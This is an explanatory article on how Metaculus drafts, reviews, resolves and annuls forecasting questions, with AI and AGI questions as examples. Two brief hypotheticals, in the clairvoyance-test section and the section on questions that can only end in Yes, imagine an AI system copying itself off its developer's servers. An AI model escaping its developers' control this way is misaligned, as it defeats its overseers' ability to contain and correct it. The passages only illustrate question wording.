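# How Metaculus writes, resolves and annuls forecasting questions, and what its AGI questions show

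## How a Metaculus question is written and reviewed

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events by assigning probabilities to them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it. The site combines users' probabilities into the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In a prediction market, by contrast, the probability comes from the price at which traders buy and sell. Once the outcome of a question is clear, Metaculus resolves the question, or declares its outcome, and scores everyone who forecast. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, readers of a good question should be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether the outcome meets the terms.

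Two of the most quoted questions on Metaculus are about the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. People who come across these forecasts elsewhere usually see just a title and a date. The outcome depends on the conditions written under the title, which can differ a good deal from the title itself.

### The parts of a question

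A question page opens with a title that states the question, such as "When will the first humans land successfully on Mars?" A background section follows, where the author explains the subject and links to sources. Metaculus' administrators, called Admins, settle the question using its resolution criteria, the written conditions for each outcome. The background normally doesn't affect the result, and the criteria take precedence if the two conflict. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the site's guide for authors, advises moving detail into fine print lower on the page when the conditions grow long. Fine print is as binding as the main criteria. It keeps the page readable, but a hurried forecaster may miss an important condition.

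Each question also has three dates. Forecasting starts on the open date and stops on the close date. The resolution date is when the author expects the answer to be known, and Metaculus calls it "often just a guess". A binding deadline has to appear in the question's text. Metaculus interprets "before 2030" as before 00:00 UTC on January 1, 2030, and it prefers "before" to "by", which is less clear. If an event could happen at any moment, like a rocket launch, the author can specify that the question closes retroactively, at some point before the launch begins.

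A binary question resolves Yes or No, a numeric question resolves to a value, and a date question resolves to a date. On numeric and date questions, forecasters spread their probability over a range that the author sets. The range can have open ends, so "When will a SpaceX Super Heavy Booster fly?" resolved as later than March 29, 2022, its upper bound, because no booster had flown by then. The AGI questions are date questions too. Metaculus also runs multiple-choice questions, including one on which of several AI scenarios will happen first before 2050. An Admin can resolve a question of any type as Ambiguous or Annulled, in which case nobody receives a score.

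### From draft to opening

Metaculus staff launch many questions, but any logged-in user can propose one. A proposal starts as a draft. Metaculus added this stage so that authors could save unfinished work without a moderator seeing it. Once the author submits the question, it is pending, and Community Moderators, who are volunteers elected by the community, review it. They comment, ask for revisions and edit the text, and Metaculus warns authors that it will "take a free hand" in editing. Moderators reject submissions that are far from ready. When a moderator accepts a question, it becomes upcoming. The public can then see it but cannot yet forecast, and the wording can still change in response to comments.

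| Stage | Who can edit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Author, users the author invites, Admins | The author writes the question |
| Pending | Author, invited users, Community Moderators, Admins | Moderators review, the author revises |
| Upcoming | Community Moderators, Admins | The public can read and comment |
| Open | Admins | Users forecast |

Metaculus estimates that moderators typically approve a sound question within a week or two. Some wait longer, because the site approves only about as many questions as its forecasters can give proper attention to. It prioritizes certain subjects, including AI.

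Moderators cannot resolve questions. When Metaculus appointed the first three, it gave them fewer powers than Admins so that they could keep forecasting. This is sensible, since someone who has forecast on a question should not resolve it.

After a question's open date, only Admins can change its text, and Metaculus strongly discourages them from doing so because people have already forecast on the old wording. If an Admin tightens a loose definition of "robot", for example, the change hurts the score of someone who had forecast 80% under the old definition. Admins do sometimes add a clarification, which is a note or edit on an open question, most readily when the question is new or its criteria contradict each other.

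### The drafting rules

Authors use the writing guide, and moderators use Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*. The rules in both allow exceptions, but a moderator who wants to break a rule should get a second opinion.

Most of the rules exist to prevent arguments afterwards. Authors should define their terms, because the answer to "will X occur?" often depends on what counts as X, and Metaculus tells them not to worry about being pedantic. They should think of borderline cases and write down how each would resolve. They should also say what happens if a data source stops publishing. If a question names a source, Admins assume that the author wants the true answer and is using the source to find it, unless the author says otherwise. In a question on whether a year was the hottest on record according to NASA, for example, NASA is only a means of finding out the temperature, but a question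 on when the World Health Organization will announce the end of a pandemic is about the announcement itself.

Two further rules are less obvious. The criteria should not depend on somebody saying particular words. Metaculus gives the example of asking when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election would concede: a politician under pressure chooses vague words, and forecasters then fight over whether they amount to a concession. The same trouble awaits any question on whether a company will declare that it has built AGI. Formal or well-defined terms are exempt. Nor should the criteria refer to the outcome of another Metaculus question. The link looks like a harmless way to save space, but it hides every condition in the other question, and forecasters who have to read the terms again in full may spot an ambiguity. (The site does offer "conditional pairs", which ask how one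 question will resolve given the outcome of another, but there the dependence is the point and the format displays it.)

Metaculus also bars authors from leaving a question's resolution to themselves, a moderator or a poll of users in the comments. It rejects a question that would take an Admin more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify the effort. This limit is fairly tight. In a study described below, an expert with AI assistance took 13 minutes on average to resolve fairly ordinary news questions, and the slowest question took 55.

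Authors also should not ask about an individual's death or write questions that would reward someone for causing harm. The current guide also excludes questions that pose a significant risk of spreading dangerous information, and it discourages those where the forecast itself could cause or prevent the event.

The rule on titles matters most for reading AI forecasts. Moderators check whether the headline question implies a stronger or weaker claim than the resolution criteria. Metaculus concedes that this is "more of an art than a science", and advises authors to remove any complicating detail that does not make the question more insightful. This advice is in tension with most of the other rules, because definitions, edge cases and fallbacks all add conditions. The title has to stay short enough to read at a glance, so a careful author can follow every rule about precision and still write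 a title that implies more than the criteria require.

### The clairvoyance test

Metaculus asks question writers to apply a check named after Philip Tetlock, a political scientist known for research on forecasting. The writer imagines giving the question to a clairvoyant who can see the future, and considers whether that person could say definitively if the criteria were met. The clairvoyant has no uncertainty about events, so any remaining doubt must come from the wording.

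Metaculus' guide lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" among its examples of failure. Suppose the clairvoyant sees an AI system copying itself to another server during a test some years from now. The copying could be a goal in itself or a step towards a goal that the developers did supply. If the behaviour grew out of training that the developers designed but did not fully understand, it is also unclear whether they supplied it. The clairvoyant can describe everything the system did and still be unable to answer the question, so two forecasters who expected exactly the same behaviour could give 10% and 90%.

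Metaculus suggests asking several narrow questions on the theme instead. For "Will the US decline as a world power?", it proposes asking whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will lose its status as the leading reserve currency, and whether publicly held debt will pass 200% of GDP. A clairvoyant could answer each of these, but two people who knew all three answers could still disagree about whether the US had declined. A question can therefore pass the test even if its answer doesn't settle what its author first wanted to know.

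### A worked example

*Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a post on *Astral Codex Ten*, a blog that holds a forecasting contest with Metaculus, gives a short example of how to make a question more precise. It starts with whether Congress will do a good job. The first revision asks whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on December 1, 2026. The second names the newspaper tracker that will supply the rating and specifies which update counts.

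The same treatment works on "Will AI replace programmers by 2030?" The source in the invented example below is the Current Population Survey, a household survey from which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes yearly employment figures by occupation.

| Revision | What it gains | What it stops measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Change "by 2030" to "before January 1, 2030" | One reading of the deadline | Anything that happens during 2030 |
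| Change "replace programmers" to "US employment of programmers in 2029 is less than half its 2024 level" | An event that somebody can count | Other countries, smaller falls, changes in the work itself, and AI as the cause |
| Count "software developers" plus "computer programmers" in the survey's annual averages | A public source that an Admin can check in minutes | People who write code under other job titles |
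| Add a fallback: if the Bureau renames a category, use its closest successor; if it publishes no 2029 figure before January 1, 2031, annul the question | Instructions for when the source fails | Little, though "closest successor" lets some discretion back in |

The third revision deals with the word "programmers". The Bureau counts computer programmers separately from software developers, who are a much larger group. Taking the word literally would have limited the question to a small occupation and left out most of the people the headline brings to mind. The deadline for the event and the resolution date also have to differ, because the average for 2029 does not exist until 2030.

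The second revision loses the most because it no longer mentions AI. The question could resolve Yes because a recession or a shift of jobs abroad cut employment by more than half. It could also resolve No even though AI wrote nearly all the code, if companies kept their staff to direct and check it. Adding "because of AI" would restore the cause, but an Admin would then have 15 minutes to settle a matter that labour economists dispute. It is better to narrow the title to "Will US employment of software developers and programmers in 2029 be less than half its 2024 level?" and to write companion questions, perhaps on developers' pay or on the share of code that AI writes according to a named annual survey. Keeping the original title above the new criteria would attract more readers, but it would break the rule on titles.

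### Automated question writing

AI can now do much of this drafting. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that wrote 1,499 binary questions and resolved them a few months later. All five authors work at FutureSearch, which builds AI research agents, so they were assessing their own product, although they hired outside forecasters for the human checks.

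The system started from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. For each one, a language model with web access proposed up to seven rough questions. Web access mattered because in earlier trials without it, models had asked about events that were no longer possible and had invented sources. A second agent turned each rough question into a full one with background and criteria, giving 14,073 in all. Other agents graded these for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve them, and only questions with the top grade on all three went through. After duplicates were removed, about one in nine remained.

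An expert forecaster resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and judged that 3 should be annulled. In one case a US government shutdown had halted data collection, and in the other two the permitted sources did not publish the necessary data. Bosse and colleagues treated every annulment rate as equally likely beforehand, which gives an estimate of (3 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 3.9%, so they report that about 96% of the questions are verifiable. They compared the estimate with a historical annulment rate of roughly 8% on Metaculus and concluded that the system matches or exceeds human-curated quality.

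"Matches" is the safer word because the 95% interval on the 3.9% runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus rate of 8%. The two sets of questions also differ. Every question from the system was binary and resolved within about three months, whereas Metaculus also asks for numbers and dates, sometimes decades ahead. The 8% looks about right for recent Metaculus questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* records 30 annulments among 327 questions (9%) in its spring 2026 tournament for forecasting bots. Outside forecasters read 149 of the automated questions and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. They accepted 112 and found the other 25 sound but trivial or dull.

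To resolve questions, the system used three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro to research each outcome, and added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 when they disagreed. It made 4 errors against the expert's 100 answers, which by the same arithmetic gives an error rate of 4.9%, or about 95% accuracy. Two of the errors were wrong answers. The other two were questions that the system answered when it should have annulled them. The expert annulled three questions, and the system annulled only one of those. Across all 1,499 questions it annulled 5, while a rate of 3.9% would imply nearly 60. It also had trouble when a No required proof that something obscure had not happened. When asked whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, the Gemini agents wrongly answered No because their searches found nothing.

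None of these figures measures whether a question still asks about what somebody wanted to know. The second agent's instructions recommend replacing a vague event with something countable, such as replacing a war between China and Taiwan with a number of missiles fired. They call faithfulness to the original question desirable but rank it below the other quality criteria. That ranking is reasonable for a benchmark, where any hard and resolvable question will do, but it may be less satisfactory to a reader who wants to know about war.

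Metaculus itself uses automation mostly for peripheral projects and tasks. It runs MiniBench, a series of two-week contests for forecasting bots, on questions that software creates and resolves from public data such as economic statistics and stock prices. Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, which announced its spring 2026 season, described a plan to add questions written by language models. Metaculus' *MiniBench* page acknowledges that the automation comes "at the cost of some question quality". For FutureEval, its main programme for measuring AI forecasters, Metaculus advertises the experience of its human writers, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of the site's analyses, describes those questions as hand-curated. Metaculus' *Streamlined, LLM-Enhanced Question Discovery* explains that a language model assigns topic tags to questions across the site.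 Neither the writing guide nor the approval checklist mentions AI in the review of submissions, which remains the job of the volunteer moderators.

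## How outcomes are decided, and when a question is voided

The Admins who resolve questions make the final decision on them. Metaculus's competition rules leave the final decision on every outcome to Metaculus "at its sole discretion". A forecaster who disagrees with an Admin's resolution can ask for a review but is not entitled to one.

### From event to resolution

An Admin resolves a question when events have met its criteria, or when it has become certain that they won't. Reaching the resolution date on the page does not resolve the question. Forecasters who think an answer is overdue can tag the Admins in a comment, at most once a week per question. On a date question, the answer is the day events met the criteria, even if the proof arrives months later. If a question asks only for a month, Metaculus uses the middle of that month by default, so "January" becomes January 15.

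Metaculus compares a question's criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters accept the text as the basis for their scores, so Admins follow a reasonable reading of it as closely as they can. Some phrases have a standard meaning across the site. For example, a "credible source" can be a news or academic article, a body with direct responsibility for the subject, or anything else that the balance of evidence supports, provided there is no significant controversy about the information's accuracy. Unsourced claims on blogs and social media usually do not count. The condition about controversy could matter a good deal for AI questions, because outside researchers often dispute companies' claims about their own systems.

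If a named source shuts down or turns out to be wrong, Admins try to replace it with an equivalent and may annul the question if they find none. A source may also change its method, which can change the answer. For example, the Global Study on Homicide put the 2021 homicide rate at 5.8 per 100,000 people, while Our World in Data, using other estimates, reported 5.0. If the site switched to the study's estimates, a question on whether its figure would exceed 5.5 would change from No to Yes. Admins accept new figures when they consider the change minor. After a substantial change, they use the old method or another source with similar estimates, and annul the question if neither is available. Question writers can override these rules by stating that the question resolves according to whatever a given source publishes, including errors.

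### Scores, early answers and corrections

Once a question resolves Yes or No, Metaculus scores the forecasts. Its *Scores FAQ* gives the formula for the Baseline score, which compares a forecast with a coin toss. On a binary question, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 50% earns 0 either way. A forecast of 80% earns +68 if the question resolves Yes and −132 if it resolves No. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible score is −897. The Peer score is also logarithmic but compares each forecast with everybody else's, so the Peer scores on a question add up to zero.

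Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. To keep them proper when a question ends early, Metaculus averages each score over the whole period the question was meant to stay open, counting the days after the answer as zero. Forecasters who were right sometimes complain about this, but without the zeros, forecasters could score better on average by misstating their beliefs.

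Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who is forecasting whether they will lose their job this year. Alex sees a 20% chance of losing it after a review this week and, if they keep it, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast is therefore 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If scores were averaged only over the time before the answer was known, Alex could do better by forecasting 99% this week, because if they lost the job, those few days would count as the entire question. This exaggerated forecast would average +68, against +36 for the honest one. When the time after the answer is known counts as zero, the honest forecast averages +56 and the exaggerated one +48.

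Retroactive closure removes those zeros, so Metaculus allows it only where the timing of an event is unknown and has no bearing on the outcome. A rocket is about as likely to fail on one day as on another, but the timing of a snap election matters because governments tend to call one when they expect to win. Metaculus also regrets approving a question on when the number of working satellites would exceed 5,000, which was to close retroactively on the launch of the 5,001st, because the closing date was also the answer. Metaculus now ignores such clauses even when they appear in the criteria, a rare exception to following the written text. The same reasoning would rule out retroactive closure for a question on when AGI will arrive.

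Admins can also re-resolve a question if they discover that the first resolution was wrong given the information available at the time. Some question writers plan for this. For example, an election question might resolve on the first media call and be re-resolved if the final count differs. But as a general policy, Metaculus does not revise prizes or placements after it has announced a tournament's winners.

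### Unclear events and unclear questions

Sometimes neither Yes nor No is defensible. An Admin resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, because reports conflict or the available material is silent. An Admin annuls a question when everybody can see what happened but the question does not provide a way to settle it, either because the criteria left a gap or because one of their assumptions failed. Both outcomes end forecasting and leave the question unscored. (Annulled has a routine use as well, in conditional pairs, for the branch whose condition did not come about.)

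Metaculus introduced the label "Annulled" in April 2023. Before that, it labelled every voided question "Ambiguous", so readers can't tell from an older question's label whether the facts were unclear or the wording was flawed. All the cases below are labelled "Ambiguous", but Metaculus has since sorted most of them by cause in its FAQ.

The Metaculus question *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?*, which drew 760 forecasters, is the clearest case of uncertain facts. It required at least 100 troops to enter. Some Russian soldiers certainly entered in February 2022, probably more than 100, but no available evidence could confirm the number.

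Criteria are underspecified when what happened is publicly known but the text does not cover it. One question asked whether Russia would order a general mobilization by January 1, 2023. Russia ordered a partial one. The criteria did not match what most people mean by "general mobilization", and they did not say how to resolve the question if the outcome fell somewhere in between. A question on when a fusion reactor would reach ignition failed because researchers define ignition differently depending on the fusion method and on which energy they count as going in and coming out. For example, an experiment can release more energy than its lasers deliver to the fuel but much less than the building draws from the grid. The question's author had assumed that "ignition" had one meaning, and it is easy to make the same mistake with "AGI".

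A question can rest on a false assumption even when every term is clear. Someone wrote a question on whether Facebook would add a feature before 2026 to explain its news feed recommendations, not knowing that Facebook had added one before the question opened. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous, but under the present definitions it would probably be annulled. An earlier event does not always make a question invalid. If somebody asks whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030, readers understand that the bombings of 1945 do not count.

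It isn't always clear which of the two labels applies. Metaculus' *What will the average cost of a ransomware kit be in 2022?* (2022) relied on a Microsoft report that no longer contained the figure, and Admins looked for another source but found none. Metaculus classes this question as Ambiguous because nobody knows the answer. But it also says that a question can be annulled if it assumed an organization would publish information and that assumption failed. The choice of label doesn't affect anyone's score, but it may change the total for somebody who counts annulments to judge how well Metaculus writes its questions.

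### Questions that can only end in Yes

Metaculus' last ground for voiding a question concerns incentives. It once asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023, through hacking or a scam, for example. A news report of such a loss would have supported a Yes. To establish a No, an Admin would have had to investigate every prediction market or assume that no reported loss meant no loss, so Metaculus voided the question. It also voided a question about whether any customer would manage to withdraw assets from FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, because Admins had no access to the records that could show nobody had.

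Resolving such a question as Yes if the event occurs and voiding it otherwise causes a problem. The table shows the effect on the Baseline score when an event has a 10% chance.

| Forecast | Score if Yes | Score if No | Average if both outcomes count | Average if only Yes counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −498 | +9.9 |
| 10% | −232 | +85 | +53 | −23 |

When both outcomes count, the honest forecaster scores 0.1 × −232 + 0.9 × 85, or about +53, on average, and the overconfident one scores very badly. When only Yes counts, the 90% of cases that end in No go unscored, and those are the cases in which the honest forecaster would have gained points and the overconfident one would have lost them. The best forecast is then the highest the site accepts, whatever the forecaster believes.

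A partial imbalance in annulments also distorts forecasts. Let q be the true chance of the event, and suppose Admins always score a Yes but score a No only with probability r. The forecast with the best average score is then q / (q + (1 − q)r). If Admins void half of all No outcomes, the best forecast for someone who believes the chance is 10% is about 18%. If they void both outcomes equally often, the best forecast is 10%. So the historical annulment rate of roughly 8% that Bosse and colleagues give for Metaculus biases forecasts only if one outcome is more likely than the other to be annulled.

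Metaculus therefore holds that a question with no clear way to resolve No should be annulled even if the event occurs. This protects the incentives, but people who foresaw a well-documented event get no credit. Question writers can avoid the problem by stating that the question resolves No if no credible report appears by a certain date. However, the question then measures whether the event is reported. For example, the answer to "Will an AI system copy itself out of its developer's servers before 2030?" would depend on whether somebody notices and publishes the fact.

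The Kyiv question had this defect, and its facts were also uncertain. An Admin explained that it could not stay open in the hope of a clearer incursion, because after February it could resolve only as Yes or Ambiguous. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) noted that the question stood at 92% while a near-copy on Insight, a real-money prediction market, stood at 52%. The only difference in wording it found was that Insight required two media reports and Metaculus one. People who expected Metaculus to void a doubtful case had a reason to forecast high, but so did people who believed that enough troops had entered, and the figures don't show how many forecasters were in each group.

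The incentive affects only forecasters who expect a question to be voided. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* thinks that Metaculus users have become quite skilled at predicting this. The Kyiv case is a small test of that claim. In May 2022, Metaculus opened a second question on whether the first would resolve ambiguously (Metaculus, 2022). The first question did resolve ambiguously, but the 28 forecasters had a Community Prediction of 50%, which earned a Baseline score of −0.5, about the same as tossing a coin. This is only one question with few forecasters, so the claim may still be right in general.

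### Clarifying a question or voiding it

In its *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament*, Metaculus commits to avoiding Ambiguous and Annulled outcomes "to the maximum extent possible". The obvious way is to fix a faulty question while it is still open. Metaculus considers a clarification suitable when the question is new, when its criteria contradict each other, or when the clarification fills a gap without substantially changing the question's meaning.

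Larger changes are unfair to people who have already forecast, as in the "robot" example. If an Admin had added a note after Russia's partial mobilization saying that it did not count, the note would have determined who gained and lost points. If two careful readers have understood a question differently and both readings are reasonable, only voiding it penalizes neither.

Metaculus asks forecasters to report ambiguities early, and it requires stronger evidence for complaints first raised after a question closes. By then an Admin can no longer fix the wording, and the person complaining often knows which outcome would help them. For example, voiding a question would change the score of a forecaster who said 99% and was wrong from −564 to 0. Manifold, where people bet play money and a market's creator normally resolves it, has the same problem with N/A, its equivalent of annulment. One participant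 in Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* treats a trader's demand for N/A as a strong signal that the market should not resolve that way, which goes too far as a general rule because the people hurt by a badly worded question are also the most likely to notice what is wrong with it.

Forecasters also have a reason not to ask for clarification early on. Another participant in that thread pointed out that a trader who asks the creator for a clarification will probably not be the first to see the answer, so someone else will profit from the insight. The effect should be weaker on Metaculus, where nobody can buy at a good price before others do. But a public answer still helps every other forecaster, and Peer scores depend on doing better than them.

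### Resolution Councils

For a few questions, Metaculus names in the criteria a person or group, called a Resolution Council, who will decide the outcome. The council chooses the resolution that best fits the question and its criteria, and Metaculus can appoint a replacement if a member is unavailable. Metaculus reserves these councils for questions it thinks could be in the top 1% on the site for impact. Otherwise, the drafting rules leave resolution to Admins.

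A council makes an Ambiguous resolution less likely, because its members can use judgement where the question's text doesn't settle the answer. But forecasters then have to predict the judges' decisions, a drawback that Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* identifies for arbiters in general. A forecaster might know exactly what an AI system will be able to do in 2030, but consider it a borderline case of AGI and think the council equally likely to decide either way. Their honest forecast would be 50%, which a reader would take as uncertainty about technology, even though the forecaster is only uncertain about the opinions of three or four people.

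### Resolving to a probability

On Manifold, unlike on Metaculus, the creator of a market can resolve it to a probability. If a market resolves to 30%, each Yes share pays 30% of its full value and each No share pays 70%. A participant in Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends this when a market depends on its creator's opinion and the creator has vanished. The participant thinks the true answer is then unknown, which is different from N/A, and that a fair estimate of what the creator would have said is better than cancelling everything.

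The same approach could work with Metaculus' formula. If the Admins thought it 30% likely that a doubtful event had happened, they could weight the score for Yes by 30% and the score for No by 70%, as in the last row below.

| Outcome | Score for a 90% forecast | Score for a 30% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +85 | −74 |
| No | −232 | +49 |
| Ambiguous or Annulled | 0 | 0 |
| Resolved to 30% (not offered) | −137 | +12 |

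If the question weren't voided, the forecaster who said 30% would keep some reward for good judgement. Rethink Priorities warns that people may stop taking part if their work can go unrewarded. The typical loss in points on Metaculus is small, as the average Baseline score across the site was only +13 in late 2023, but forecasters also lose the hours they spent on research.

One drawback is that forecasters would have to predict the Admins' later estimate as well as the event. An Admin who copied the Community Prediction would reward people for agreeing with each other. On a market, a creator who resolved a question at the current price would tempt large holders to push the price in their favour just before the end.

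Unpredictable rulings are more costly when traders have money at stake. In the discussion of *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, a contributor compares a market with a 5% risk of ending ambiguously to a security that tracks Google's share price but has a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive's head instead. This comparison fits an arbitrary Yes or No better than N/A, which at least returns the stake. The same contributor worries about traders who buy at 70% on one site and sell at 80% on another, since they can lose heavily if the two sites settle an ambiguity differently.

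Resolving a question to a probability works better when the facts are uncertain than when the wording is faulty. For the Kyiv question, there was a true number of soldiers, and an Admin could have estimated the chance that it exceeded 100. For the mobilization question, there were no facts left to find out. Resolving it to 30% would only have expressed how much weight an Admin gave to each reading of the text, which forecasters had no way to research.

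## When wording and intent come apart: disputed AI questions

When a question turns out to be badly worded, an Admin can apply the text as written, follow what the author evidently wanted to know, or annul the question. Metaculus prefers to apply the text and annuls as a fallback. This mostly protects forecasters, but people who read the forecasts want something slightly different.

### The case for the text

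Metaculus compares criteria to a contract because forecasters accept the text when they take part. It also appeals to fairness. Suppose two careful readers agree about what will happen but disagree about whether the wording covers it, so one forecasts 90% and the other 10%. If the Admin resolves the question as Yes, their Baseline scores are +85 and −232, although the second forecaster made no mistake about the world. Such disagreement also makes the forecast less useful to everyone else. If half the forecasters hold each reading, the Community Prediction is a median of answers to two different questions, and it may match nobody's opinion.

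The contract comparison is weaker than it looks, because when a term is ambiguous, courts often consider what the parties were trying to achieve. The points about fairness and information are stronger, but they only show that forecasters need to interpret a question the same way, which the text usually lets them do. When a question has an obvious purpose and an odd phrase, most forecasters may go by the purpose, and a literal ruling would then cause the unfairness that Metaculus wants to avoid.

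Metaculus isn't strictly literal. Its question about Facebook's news feed could arguably have resolved Yes on a literal reading, because the feature already existed, but Metaculus annulled it. Metaculus took that question to be about the first such feature, but it takes the one about a nuclear detonation in a Japanese city to be about the next detonation. The two titles have the same grammar, so the difference can only come from what the authors meant. Metaculus used intent to find the flaw in the Facebook question, but not to choose an outcome. That seems right in this case, since a Yes would have rewarded people for knowing that the feature already existed.

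### The case for intent

Accountants have a similar argument. American accounting standards rely heavily on detailed rules, while international standards rely more on general principles such as consistency and full disclosure. Detailed rules are predictable and work even when nobody trusts the people applying them, but regulators have to keep revising them as companies find loopholes. General principles work better in situations nobody foresaw, provided the people applying them are trustworthy.

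Forecasters tend to want questions resolved by the written rules, but readers and sponsors want an answer to the question they had in mind. For example, a question about the number of COVID-19 cases in early 2020 could easily become a forecast of how fast governments rolled out tests. Every forecaster would still get a fair score, but a reader who wanted to know about the disease would learn little.

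One remedy is for question writers to state a question's purpose next to its criteria. Admins would use the purpose to choose between readings of unclear wording, but would still follow clear wording even where it defeated the purpose. Metaculus would then resolve some questions that it now annuls, while precise but misguided questions would resolve as they do now.

The main objection to adding a written purpose to a question is that people disagree about which wording is clear. A small group of like-minded forecasters can usually guess what an author meant, but a popular Metaculus question draws hundreds of strangers. The written purpose can also be ambiguous. It looks most useful for questions that stay open for decades, because no author can foresee all their edge cases. It would add little to a question about next month's inflation figure.

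Rethink Priorities even suggests that some vagueness can be good if no precise wording captures the aim and a trusted arbiter can apply the spirit of the question. But it also gives a discouraging example, a 2016 bet between two people on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. They needed an arbiter to settle what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the arbiter still wasn't certain that the ruling was correct.

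Automation could also shift the balance without anyone deciding that it should. In the trial by Bosse and colleagues, the Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions on their own, and all five annulments came from Claude. The Gemini agents tended to believe search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. An Admin who worked this way would resolve questions by what seemed true, regardless of what the text required.

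### Who pays for a mismatch

According to Rethink Priorities, a gap between a question's wording and its intent harms different people depending on whether forecasters anticipate it. The exchange Tradesports once offered a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the contract resolved No because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it. Traders had apparently assumed that a launch would be confirmed, so they lost money, but the price gave observers a reasonable forecast of the launch. If traders had expected the department not to confirm it, they would have avoided the loss, but anyone using the price to forecast a launch would have been misled.

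A forecaster can make the same mistake even when nobody disputes the ruling. In Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, a contestant describes doing badly on whether Argentina's poverty rate would be lower in the first half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. The contestant had considered whether living standards change much in a year, which they rarely do. But the criteria depended on a poverty index, which could move quickly between two readings and did.

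In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". He gives no examples, and the remark also covers real-money markets, where people have much more to gain from a technicality. The contest that Metaculus runs with Alexander's blog had 33 questions in 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, and Entropic Thoughts counts 32 binary questions that reached a definite outcome. That is a good record for avoiding voided questions, but it doesn't show whether any questions resolved on a technicality, which is what Alexander complains about.

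Alexander expects AI forecasters to solve the problem, because people can ask them anything in their own words. But nobody can score an answer to a question that never resolves. The evidence that AI forecasters now match the best humans comes from questions with settled outcomes, and skill on those may not carry over to other questions. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if X happens, will Y?") than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote.

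### Four ways that wording fails

*Best practices for question writing*, a page of the AI Forecasting Dictionary, lists common failures in questions about AI. Four of them concern differences between a question's wording and its intent.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A term has several meanings | "AGI", or "hardcoded knowledge" |
| Underspecification | The criteria omit a possible outcome | A journal article finds that speech recognition software beats people in some domains and loses in most others |
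| Spurious resolution | An event fits the text but misses the point | The US nationalizes Ford to save its car factories, and Ford happens to own a self-driving research division, so "an AI lab" has been nationalized |
| Trivial pathway | Something uninteresting decides the outcome | Hardly anyone enters the yearly contest for programs that play Angry Birds, so no superhuman player appears |

Admins tend to notice ambiguity and underspecification because these flaws make a question hard to resolve. Spurious resolutions and trivial pathways are harder to catch because the question can resolve without difficulty and look normal in the site's track record. Making the wording more precise to remove ambiguity can also make these two problems more likely, as in the question on programmers' jobs.

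### AI questions that Metaculus voided

The Loebner Prize was a competition based on the Turing test, in which judges converse with people and programs and try to tell them apart. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) asked when a program would win the silver medal by passing the test. The prize is no longer held, as *On the Loebner silver prize a Turing test* notes, and this is probably why Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous.

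The end of a competition is a trivial pathway, since it has nothing to do with how well programs converse. The question's five forecasters had a median of July 2031 and put only 0.5% on dates after 2100. They seem to have been forecasting AI progress and to have barely allowed for the prize disappearing first. Using another source would not have helped, because the event being forecast was the award itself. An author who cared about the technology could have asked when a program would pass a test of the same kind, whoever ran it, but would have had to define the test. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026* left the medal out of its title and had 791 forecasters.

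Metaculus also annulled "When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts?", on which 185 people had forecast a median date of August 2032. The title can mean better than the average user, the best user or the Community Prediction, and it leaves unclear whether an AI counts if it reads other people's forecasts before making its own. By November 2026, Alexander was reporting that AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans in contests including the Metaculus Cup. On a loose reading, the event in the title happened almost six years before the median date, but forecasters who had expected it early received no credit. Narrower questions on the subject have worked better. In one, forecasters had put the chance that an AI system will beat human professionals in a forecasting tournament by 2030 at 98%.

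The annulled question in the 2025 Astral Codex Ten contest was the most popular of these. Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) asked whether people could do so "using one of these major AI interfaces" before 2026. It opened on January 10, 2025, and drew about 1,300 forecasters, who put the chance at 75%. Metaculus annulled the question effective January 30, two days before it was due to take a snapshot of forecasts for scoring. The label "annulled" implies that Metaculus found fault with the question and did not doubt the facts.

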